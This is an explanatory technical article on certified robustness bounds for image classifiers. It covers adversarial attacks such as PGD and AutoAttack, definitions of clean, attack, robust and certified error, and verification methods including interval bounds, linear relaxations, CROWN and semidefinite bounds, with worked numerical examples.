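# Certified robustness bounds for classifiers and what they cost in accuracy

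## Adversarial inputs, attacks and proofs

A certified classifier comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given input, no alteration of a stated kind and size can change the class it assigns. Researchers developed such proofs because tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a trained classifier err, a weakness that two groups described independently in 2013. Nearly all of this work concerns image classifiers. Networks built to allow such proofs usually have lower clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images they label correctly) than other networks, and how much of this loss is avoidable is still unknown.

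### Scores, margins and perturbation sets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour, scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier, in practice a neural network, computes a score for every class on a fixed list and answers with the highest-scoring class. The margin of the true class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the answer is right as long as the margin is above zero. If a photograph of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.9.

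An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the margin negative, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that such inputs take little computation to find, although small random noise rarely produces them.

A linear classifier with two classes shows why small changes to an input can have a large effect. Its margin is a weighted sum of the input numbers. If an attacker can move every number by up to ε, the worst attack moves each one by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 input numbers and an average absolute weight of 0.1, shifting each number by 0.01, which is too little to see, can lower the margin by about 3. Deep networks are not linear, so no formula this simple gives their worst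 case.

A robustness claim applies only to a specified set of alterations. The perturbation set of an input x, written S(x), contains every altered version that the attacker may use, usually all points within a distance ε of x. The attacker is also usually assumed to have full knowledge of the network and its weights. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes distance as a proxy for imperceptibility, which is hard to define formally. A distance bound does not cover a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can be robust to changes that large.

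### Attacks give lower bounds, proofs give upper bounds

Training and testing both rely on a loss, a number L(f(x), y) that is large when the scores f(x) disagree with the true label y. The adversarial loss is the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set:

adversarial loss at (x, y) = max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ in S(x).

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversarial loss is 1 exactly when some point in the set is misclassified. Its average over all inputs is the robust error. Some papers instead use "adversarial loss" for the loss at the point an attack finds, which can be smaller than the maximum over the set.

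Computing this maximum exactly is NP-complete for standard networks, which are built from ReLU units. These units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Raghunathan and colleagues reported in 2018 that exact methods could take several hours for a single image, even on a network with a few hundred ReLU units. Researchers therefore bound the maximum from below and above.

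An attack searches S(x) for a point with high loss, and the loss at any point it finds is a lower bound on the maximum over S(x). Finding a misclassified point shows that the classifier is not robust at x, but if the attack fails, a better search might still succeed. A proof gives an upper bound on the maximum loss, typically by considering a larger set of scores that includes all those S(x) could produce and some it could not, because the worst case in this larger set is easier to find. If the true class has a positive margin even in that worst case, the input is safe from every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented. Otherwise, the input may be vulnerable or the bound may just be loose. Over a whole test set, the error measured by attack is therefore at most the robust error, while the certified error, the share of inputs without a proof, is at least the robust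 error.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point of the perturbation set, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), takes a small step that way, moves the result back to the nearest permitted point if the step has left the set, and repeats. For a limit on each separate number, one step is

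x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓ L) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the move back into the set. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

Adversarial training uses PGD to alter the training images at each update, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered versions. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) frames this as minimising the average adversarial loss, with PGD approximating the maximum loss within the attack budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the paper's network reached 95.2% clean accuracy under ordinary training. After adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 per number, its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. The network was the same in both attacks, so the drop of about four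 points is due entirely to the stronger attack.

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that more attack effort would not lower the measured accuracy much further. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence about gradient-based attacks but, as they acknowledged, it does not rule out isolated points of much higher loss that such a search would miss. Adversarial training is therefore an empirical defence, meaning that researchers measure its robustness by attacking the trained model and have no proof of the result.

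PGD's success also depends on settings the tester picks, and a defender who picks them badly overestimates the model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) removed this choice in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* by assembling AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. FAB looks for the nearest misclassified point, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

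The second loss is included because the usual one can fail silently. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Dividing all its scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, made PGD work again.

AutoAttack became the usual test for empirical defences. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed its results for more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark. It gives only a lower bound on error, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the ultimate attack.

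Proofs and attacks occasionally give close bounds on a network's robust error. One network in Croce and Hein's comparison, trained by a certified method on handwritten digits, came with a proof of robustness for 93.32% of the test images at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack failed to break 93.96% of the test images, so the network's robust error must lie between 6.04% and 6.68%. The range is seldom this narrow for a network trained only against attacks, because the available proofs give weak bounds for it.

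### Measuring the size of a change

Most papers measure the size of a change to an input with one of two distances. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value in an image change by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An ℓ2 budget allows either a large change to a few pixels or a faint change to all of them.

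The same radius permits much larger changes to an image in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ2 norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If every value changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε × √3,072, or about 55.4 ε. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 therefore permits changes of ℓ2 length up to about 0.43, and 8/255 permits up to about 1.74. Many papers that test ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10 use a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

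Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) converted ℓ2 certificates into ℓ∞ certificates in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. A proof for every change of ℓ2 length up to 0.435 also covers every ℓ∞ change up to 2/255, because the ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ∞ box. By the same rule, a proof at ℓ2 radius 36/255 covers only about 0.65/255 in ℓ∞, less than one brightness step. However, that ℓ2 budget also allows a single number to move by 36 steps, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids, so neither test contains the other.

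Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 in *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* so that the ℓ2 ball would have roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ box of radius 2/255. Their approximate conversion multiplies the ℓ∞ radius by √(d/π), where d is the number of input dimensions. This gives 36/255 only if d counts the 1,024 pixels, since using all 3,072 input values gives about 62/255. The radius is best read as a convention, and higher certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255 than at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 does not indicate a better method.

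### The test datasets

Four collections of labelled images supply most of the results.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 10 | 50,000 | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet | reduced ImageNet photographs | 200 | 100,000 | 12,288 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | about 150,000 at the usual crop |

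*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes MNIST as much easier than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet as much harder than CIFAR-10. The undefended networks in its experiments scored 99.3% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet. Typical ℓ∞ tests also allow larger perturbations on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The limit is usually 0.1 or 0.3 on MNIST, but only 2/255 or 8/255 (about 0.008 or 0.03) on CIFAR-10. A robust accuracy above 90% on MNIST is therefore weak evidence of robustness on photographs.

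Computation also limits how many images can be certified. Salman and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet. With 500 images, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about two points, so small differences between ImageNet results may be noise.

### Why researchers turned to proofs

Defences against adversarial inputs kept failing. In 2016, defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another, seemed to stop existing attacks, but stronger ones soon defeated it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten of the detection methods they examined by tailoring the attack's loss function to each one.

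The next year Athalye and colleagues studied nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, random or numerically useless, so PGD failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Some defences passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient but barely changed it. The attackers ran that step as normal but treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. Against random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budgets the defenders had set.

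Papers continued to overstate robustness after better testing guidelines appeared. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on 49 published models in 2020, 48 were less robust than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under one of the four attacks and 0% under another.

Adversarial training held up much better. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in it, and AutoAttack lowered the reported robustness of a Mądry-style CIFAR-10 network only from about 47% to 44%. Not every empirical defence failed, then, but published attack results were a poor guide to which ones would hold. One reason, as Athalye and colleagues point out, is that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does.

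Raghunathan and colleagues presented their certificate as a possible end to the "arms race" between attack and defence. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST to a clean error of 4.2% and proved that no attack moving each pixel by at most 0.1 could push its error above 35%. At almost the same time, Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, proved that the same attacks could not push the error of a deeper, convolutional network above 5.8%. They argued that where being fooled even once could have serious consequences, only a guarantee against an attacker with full knowledge of the network would be enough.

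## Certified error and the inputs counted as perturbable

Wong and Kolter's 5.8% certified error on handwritten digits is the share of test images for which their method could not prove that the network would classify correctly under attack. The network misclassifies some of these images without any attack, and an attack can make it misclassify others. For the rest, the experiment did not determine whether a successful attack existed. Published robustness figures combine these cases in different ways, so the measures need exact definitions.

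### Four error rates

Take a classifier f and a test set of inputs x with true labels y. Each error rate is the share of the whole test set that meets a condition:

- Clean error: f(x) ≠ y.
- Attack error: a stated attack finds a point x′ in the perturbation set S(x) with f(x′) ≠ y.
- Robust error: such a point exists, whether or not anyone finds it.
- Certified error: a stated verifier (a program that searches for proofs) does not prove that f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

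They always come in the same order:

clean error ≤ attack error ≤ robust error ≤ certified error.

The first inequality holds because the perturbation set includes the unaltered input, so an image that the network already misclassifies counts as an error under attack even if the attack changes nothing. The other two hold because attacks give a lower bound on the robust error and proofs give an upper bound.

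The last inequality assumes the verifier is sound, meaning it never certifies an unsafe input. Proofs of soundness often treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), a paper on attacks that exploit this rounding, distinguishes the radius the mathematics guarantees from the one an implementation computes, which may be too large.

Robust error depends only on the classifier, the test set and the perturbation set. Attack error also depends on the attack, and certified error also depends on the verifier and its time limit. Certified error counts an image as perturbable if the verifier did not prove it safe, which includes images that nobody knows how to break.

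The names vary between papers. Wong and Kolter call the certified error "robust error". Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use "adversarial error" for the true share of breakable inputs. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) gives the formula for that true share and calls it "certified test error", but estimates it from certified radii because it is hard to compute. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which quantity each one computed.

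### Sorting the test images

The clean, PGD and certified error rates divide a test set into four groups. Wong and Kolter trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. It misclassified 1.80% of the unaltered test images. PGD broke another 2.31%, raising the error to 4.11%. The certified error was 5.82%, which leaves 1.71% of the images undecided, because PGD did not break them and the method did not prove them safe. The method certified the remaining 94.18%.

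Wong and Kolter also tested an ordinarily trained network. It made fewer mistakes on unaltered images (1.07%), but the one-step fast gradient sign attack raised its error to 50.01% and PGD raised it to 81.68%. Its certified error was 100%, meaning the method could not prove that any image was safe from changes of the size tested. PGD failed on 18.32% of the images, and the bound could not establish whether another attack would succeed on those. Against much smaller changes, the method could certify the network's correctly classified images up to a distance of about 0.007, compared with about 0.1 for the network trained to minimise the bound.

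A network with a certified error of 100% may therefore be one that an attacker can break on almost every input, or one that is fairly robust but hard to analyse. Brau and colleagues describe robustness and certifiability as logically independent. The bound can also be informative for ordinarily trained networks. Wong and Kolter also classified human activities from smartphone data, with a budget of 0.05. An ordinarily trained network with one hidden layer had 63.82% attack error and 81.56% certified error, so 18.44% of the inputs could be certified without any special training.

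The same sorting works for colour photographs. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrains the main certified methods under equal conditions and reports clean, attack and certified accuracy together. One of them, MTL-IBP, trains on a weighted sum of the loss under attack and a computed bound. The table gives each group as a percentage of the test set, using Wong and Kolter's networks for MNIST and Mao and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10.

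| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Training | Already wrong | Broken by attack | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | for the bound | 1.80 | 2.31 | 1.71 | 94.18 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07 | 80.61 | 18.32 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 21.18 | 11.13 | 3.28 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 11.33 | 16.26 | about 72 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 45.72 | 18.26 | 0.61 | 35.41 |

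The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has a certified error close to 100%, yet it classified 72.41% of the images correctly under attack, more than the 67.69% for MTL-IBP at the same budget. A high certified error therefore does not mean that attacks will usually succeed. The estimate of zero certified accuracy is also rough, because it comes from the first ten test images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. Even if the verifier could certify 26% of all images, it would fail on all ten images in a random sample about one time in twenty.

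At 8/255, only 0.61% of the images are undecided for MTL-IBP. Nearly all of its certified error comes from images that the network misclassifies or that the attack succeeds on, so a better verifier could hardly reduce that error.

### How the verifier changes the count

Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every undecided image by finding either a proof or a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues built one and ran it on Wong and Kolter's MNIST network. It resolved the whole test set in about ten hours on eight processors and gave an exact robust error of 4.38%. The attack had therefore come close to the exact error, and about 144 of the 171 undecided images were safe, while about 27 were breakable. These counts are approximate because Tjeng and colleagues list the network's clean error as 1.89%, not 1.80%.

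The count can also change with the software. Tjeng and colleagues ran the same mathematical problem through three solvers, with a time limit for each image. The commercial solver Gurobi resolved every image. The open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK only bounded the robust error, between 4.30% and 4.82% for Cbc and between 3.50% and 7.30% for GLPK. With GLPK, the nominally exact method ran out of time on almost 4% of the images, so it gave a higher certified error than Wong and Kolter's bound, which takes much less computation.

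Attack error and certified error can both be far from the exact robust error. When Tjeng and colleagues trained the same architecture with Wong and Kolter's method for a budget of 0.4, the exact robust error was 48.98%. PGD found an error of 39.22%, and Wong and Kolter's bound gave 62.49%. PGD missed an adversarial example most often when the closest one lay near the edge of the perturbation set.

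A lower certified error does not always mean a more robust network. Tjeng and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network with the same architecture as Wong and Kolter's. It had a clean error of 0.96%, and their verifier placed its robust error between 4.21% and 7.21% at a budget of 0.1. Wong and Kolter's network has a robust error of exactly 4.38%, so its certified error is lower, but the adversarially trained network may be slightly more robust. Finding out would take more computation, and the verifier already needed an average of 136 seconds per image for the adversarially trained network, compared with 3.5 seconds for Wong and Kolter's.

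The choice of verifier also makes a large difference on CIFAR-10. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which introduced MTL-IBP, compares three levels of verification effort on the same trained weights. The first, interval bound propagation, requires the least computation and passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the layers. The second adds CROWN, which bounds the network with linear functions and is still fast. The third adds a complete verifier, which is used if both fail and splits the problem into cases for up to 1,800 seconds per image.

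| Certified accuracy of MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 0.00% | 34.64% |
| Best fast bound (intervals or CROWN) | 51.35% | 34.64% |
| Complete verification | 63.24% | 35.44% |

At 2/255, the network's certified error is 100%, 48.65% or 36.76%, depending on the verifier. At 8/255, the choice of verifier hardly matters. The computed bound had a weight of 0.5 in the training loss of the 8/255 network but only 0.004 in that of the 2/255 network. This likely explains the difference, because training did much less to make the 2/255 network easy to verify.

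Fast bounds can also misrank networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, selected the MTL-IBP networks with the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, then compared their rankings under CROWN and under complete verification. The rank correlation was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255, where the sample was ten networks. By contrast, cutting the complete verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change which CIFAR-10 networks offered the best trade-offs.

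### Stable predictions and correct predictions

A certificate at an input shows that the prediction stays the same for nearby inputs, but the prediction may still be wrong. If a network labels a photograph of a cat as "dog" with a large margin, a verifier may well prove that every small change to the image leaves the label "dog". Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the true label, which a deployed classifier does not have when it is used. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because researchers compute it on labelled test images and count only those whose predictions are both correct and provably stable.

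Wong and Kolter therefore state two versions of their guarantee. To measure certified error, they bound the margin of the true class over the perturbation set. For new inputs, they bound the margin of the predicted class instead. If that margin stays positive everywhere within ε of the input, the classifier accepts the input; otherwise, it flags it as possibly adversarial.

This test catches every adversarial input within its assumptions. Suppose an attacker starts from an image x that the network classifies correctly and moves it by at most ε to a point x′ that the network misclassifies. Then x lies within ε of x′, and the network classifies the two differently. The prediction at x′ is therefore not stable within ε, so no sound verifier can certify it, and the test flags x′.

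The argument holds only if the network classifies the original image correctly, because a misclassification can also be stable and pass the test. The whole change must stay within ε in the certificate's norm, and the verifier must be sound for the network as it actually runs, including its rounding. The distance must also be the same in both directions, as it is for any distance defined by a norm.

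The drawback is that the test flags harmless inputs. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network is correct and certified on 94.18% of the unaltered test images, so the test accepts at least that many. It may also accept some of the 1.80% that the network misclassifies, if those predictions are stable, so it flags between 4.02% and 5.82% of unaltered images. Wong and Kolter observed that misclassified images tend to lie closer to a decision boundary, so the test probably flags many of them, but this isn't guaranteed. On their ordinarily trained network, the test would flag at least 98.93% of unaltered images, which makes it useless as a detector.

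### Fixed budgets, curves and averages

A certified accuracy of 94.18% at ε = 0.1 does not measure robustness to larger changes. One way to report more is to compute a certified radius for each input, a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same. *MACER* (2020), a paper on training for large radii, describes it as a lower bound on the robust radius, the largest distance within which the prediction actually stays the same. An input counts towards certified accuracy at ε if its predicted class is correct and its certified radius is at least ε.

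Once each input has a certified radius, researchers can plot certified accuracy against ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε is zero and never rises as ε grows. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified defences, instead uses a table of certified accuracy at twelve radii. For methods that test one budget at a time, finding the radius requires a search over ε. Wong and Kolter needed five or six steps of Newton's method for each image.

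Curves of certified error against budget matter because the network with the lower error at one budget can have the higher error at another. In Wong and Kolter's experiment, training for a budget of 0.1 raised the certified radii to about 0.1. Another network might certify fewer inputs at 0.1 but more at 0.15, and a comparison at 0.1 alone would not show this.

Some papers reduce the curve to one number, the average certified radius, in which misclassified inputs count as zero. This metric is common in work on randomised smoothing, where the classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input and the radius grows with the share of copies that agree. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using it. The radius grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%, so a few very easy inputs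 can outweigh many hard ones. With noise of standard deviation 1, raising agreement from 99% to 99.9% increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising agreement from zero to 76% on a hard input adds about the same amount.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes. One always gives the same answer, so it is right half the time and all its noisy copies agree. The other is right on every input, with 90% agreement. The average radius depends on how many noisy copies the test uses, because a larger sample can establish a higher level of agreement:

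| Noisy copies per input | Always the same answer | Always right, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead. Plotting certified accuracy against radius would show its weakness, since it never rises above 50%, while the other classifier reaches 100% at small radii.

Real methods show a similar bias. Sun and colleagues found that newer training methods for smoothing had higher average radii than plain training on noisy images, but lower clean accuracy, and had higher certified accuracy only at larger radii. They also reviewed papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that customised their models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based that claim on average radius without an improvement at every radius.

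The treatment of misclassified images also affects figures that use a fixed budget. The MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained for 8/255 is certified on 35.41% of all test images. Its clean accuracy is 54.28%, so it is certified on 65% of the images it classifies correctly. The higher percentage leaves out the network's mistakes on unaltered images. Counting every stable prediction, right or wrong, would also raise the 35.41% figure, but a network that always gave the same answer would then score 100%.

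### From test images to new images

A sound certificate for a tested image has no sampling error unless the method itself uses random samples, but an estimate of certified accuracy on new images always has some. If a method certifies a share p of n randomly chosen test images, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a certified accuracy of 64%, this is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images and 1.5 points with 1,000. Slow verifiers encourage the use of small test subsets, so a method with tighter bounds may also give a less precise estimate of certified accuracy.

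Results also vary between training runs. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected networks with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 percentage points, so they disregard differences of half a point or less from earlier results. By this standard, the published differences between several certified methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are too small to rank them. In the CTBENCH results, four of the six methods have certified accuracies between 35.25% and 35.41%.

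Many researchers also choose their training settings using results on the test set, which makes the best result too optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by repeating their search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. The networks chosen this way had worse trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy on the test set, always at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255. The certificates for individual test images remain valid, but Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods would do on new images.

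## How an upper bound on the adversarial loss is computed

Certifying an input requires a proven lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. For ReLU networks, the computation bounds each neuron's value and uses those bounds to derive a lower bound on the margin. Substituting the margin bound into the loss gives an upper bound on the adversarial loss. Methods differ mainly in how much information they keep about how neurons vary together, and keeping more usually takes more time.

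A network small enough to check by hand shows each step. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

margin of the true class = h1 − h2 + 1.5

At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1 and the margin is 1.5. Suppose the attacker can change each input number by up to 0.6, so x1 lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and x2 between −0.6 and 0.6. Where both sums are positive, the ReLUs change nothing and the margin is 2·x2 + 1.5, which falls to 0.3 at x2 = −0.6. The margin is never lower in the rest of the box, so the input is safe, although some methods cannot prove it.

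### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes each neuron's limits from those of the previous layer. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies positive weights by the lower limits of their inputs and negative weights by the upper limits, then adds the products. It swaps the lower and upper limits to find the sum's upper limit. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

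In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −0.2 and 2.2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2.2. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 0 − 2.2 + 1.5 = −0.7. This is negative, so the method can't certify the input. The bound is loose because it combines h1 = 0 with h2 = 2.2, but h2 reaches 2.2 only at the point (1.6, −0.6), where h1 = 1.

The error in interval bounds can grow quickly with depth. Wong and Kolter tested a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, its first output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, but the interval bounds were −11.68 and 13.47. Interval bounds are therefore useful mainly for networks whose training has kept the bounds tight.

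### The triangle relaxation

Linear methods keep each neuron tied to its input. If the input p of a ReLU unit cannot change sign within the perturbation set, the unit is stable. It either passes p on or outputs zero, and a linear function describes it exactly. An unstable unit has a lower input limit l below zero and an upper limit u above zero, so its graph has a bend at zero. Wong and Kolter replace the rule h = max(0, p) for such a unit with three inequalities:

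h ≥ 0,  h ≥ p,  h ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

These constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the graph. The unit's actual outputs lie only on the two lower sides, but the relaxation also allows the rest of the triangle.

Both units in the example are unstable, with l = −0.2 and u = 2.2. The top side of each triangle has a slope of 2.2/2.4, or 11/12, so h2 is at most 11/12 × (x1 − x2 + 0.2).

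Minimising the margin under these constraints is a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably. The minimum lies at the input (0.6, −0.6), where h1 is zero. The second unit equals 1.2 there, but its triangle allows values up to 1.283. The lowest margin is therefore 0 − 1.283 + 1.5, or about 0.217, which is positive and so certifies the input. With more than two classes, the method solves one such programme for each wrong class, and all the minima must be positive.

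If no unit is unstable, the linear bound is exact. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) compared two MNIST networks, each with 500 hidden units, at a budget of 0.1 in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. In the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, 20% of the units switched between zero and positive output on a typical input, and the linear bound left 22% of test images without a proof. In the other network, trained for a different certificate, 75% of the units switched, and the bound left 97% of test images without a proof. PGD gave similar errors on the two networks, 18% and 15%, so the linear bound differed far more between them than their measured robustness did.

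### One backward pass instead of a solver

Solving linear programmes for every image is slow, and took Raghunathan and colleagues about five minutes per image on a four-core processor. Wong and Kolter avoided the solver by using duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any permitted solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Even a rough solution of the dual therefore gives a valid bound, though a looser one. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network, much like the pass that computes gradients in training, produces a permitted solution.

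In the example, the pass replaces each ReLU with a single line and collects the terms. The second unit lowers the margin, so the calculation needs an upper limit on it, which is the top side of its triangle. The first unit raises the margin and needs a lower limit. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, and Wong and Kolter use the slope of the top side, u/(u − l), here too. This gives

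margin ≥ 11/12 × (x1 + x2) − 11/12 × (x1 − x2 + 0.2) + 1.5 = 1.833·x2 + 1.317.

The terms in x1 cancel, which interval limits cannot capture. Because the right-hand side is linear, the attacker can lower it by at most the budget times the sum of the absolute coefficients, as with a linear classifier. This gives 1.317 − 0.6 × 1.833 = 0.217, which matches the solver's answer, although in general a single pass can give a looser bound than the solver. For an ℓ2 budget, the ℓ2 length of the coefficients replaces their absolute sum.

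Deeper networks also need the limits l and u for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter compute these layer by layer with the same bound, treating each neuron as if it were the output. This step is the slowest because it needs one pass for every input dimension and one for every unstable neuron. They considered it infeasible for ImageNet without further approximations.

CROWN, a closely related method from 2018, also carries linear limits backwards but chooses the slope of the lower line separately for each unit. Its usual rule sets the slope to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. In the example, the first unit gets slope 1, and the bound becomes 0.200. Slope 0 would have given −0.7, no better than the interval bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes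 by gradient ascent. The best slope in the example is 11/12, which gives 0.217 again.

### From the margin to the loss

Certified training requires a bound on the adversarial loss as well as on the margin. Wong and Kolter's theorem provides one for any loss that stays the same when the same number is added to every score and never decreases when a wrong class's score rises or the true class's score falls.

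Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has both. Write m_j for the true class's score minus the score of a wrong class j. Then

cross-entropy = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)), summed over the wrong classes.

Only differences between scores appear, so a constant added to all of them cancels. Each term also grows as its m_j shrinks. Now let b_j be a proved lower bound on m_j over the perturbation set S(x). For cross-entropy, the theorem states that

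max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ in S(x) ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−b_j)).

The theorem holds because each m_j is at least b_j at every permitted point x′, so replacing m_j with b_j cannot decrease the sum. The theorem also applies to the loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Averaging the bound on this loss over a test set gives the certified error. The theorem does not apply to squared error on the raw scores, because adding a constant to every score changes that error.

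The bound on the loss can be loose even if every b_j is exact. One altered image may be the worst for "dog" and another for "truck", but the formula adds the two worst cases as if a single image produced both. This cannot happen with two classes, where cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)). In the example, the loss is 0.201 at the unaltered input and 0.554 at the true worst case. The table compares the bounds at a budget of 0.6, and its last column shows the largest budget at which each method can certify the input.

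| Method | Lower bound on margin | Upper bound on loss | Certifies up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | 0.300 | 0.554 | 0.750 |
| Linear programme | 0.217 | 0.591 | 0.683 |
| CROWN, slope 1 | 0.200 | 0.598 | 0.667 |
| Intervals | −0.700 | 1.103 | 0.375 |

A cross-entropy bound below log 2, about 0.693, always certifies the input, because every b_j must then be positive. The interval bound is above this value, and the others are below it. The last column also shows that a bound can be loose even when no neuron is unstable. At budgets below 0.5, neither unit is unstable and the linear bound is exact, but the interval bound fails to certify the input above 0.375 because it doesn't account for the inputs that the two units share.

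### The semidefinite bound

The linear relaxation gives each neuron its own triangle. Raghunathan and colleagues' 2018 semidefinite bound also captures how neurons vary together. It uses the fact that h = max(0, p) is equivalent to three conditions: h ≥ 0, h ≥ p and h(h − p) = 0. The last condition contains products, so the method puts all products of inputs and neuron values in one matrix and treats the entries as new variables. A true matrix of products has rank one, but this is hard to enforce, so the method requires only that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem convex. In the worked example, the resulting margin bound is about 0.238, between the linear bound and the true value. For a single neuron the linear bound is tighter, so the semidefinite bound's advantage comes from treating several neurons together.

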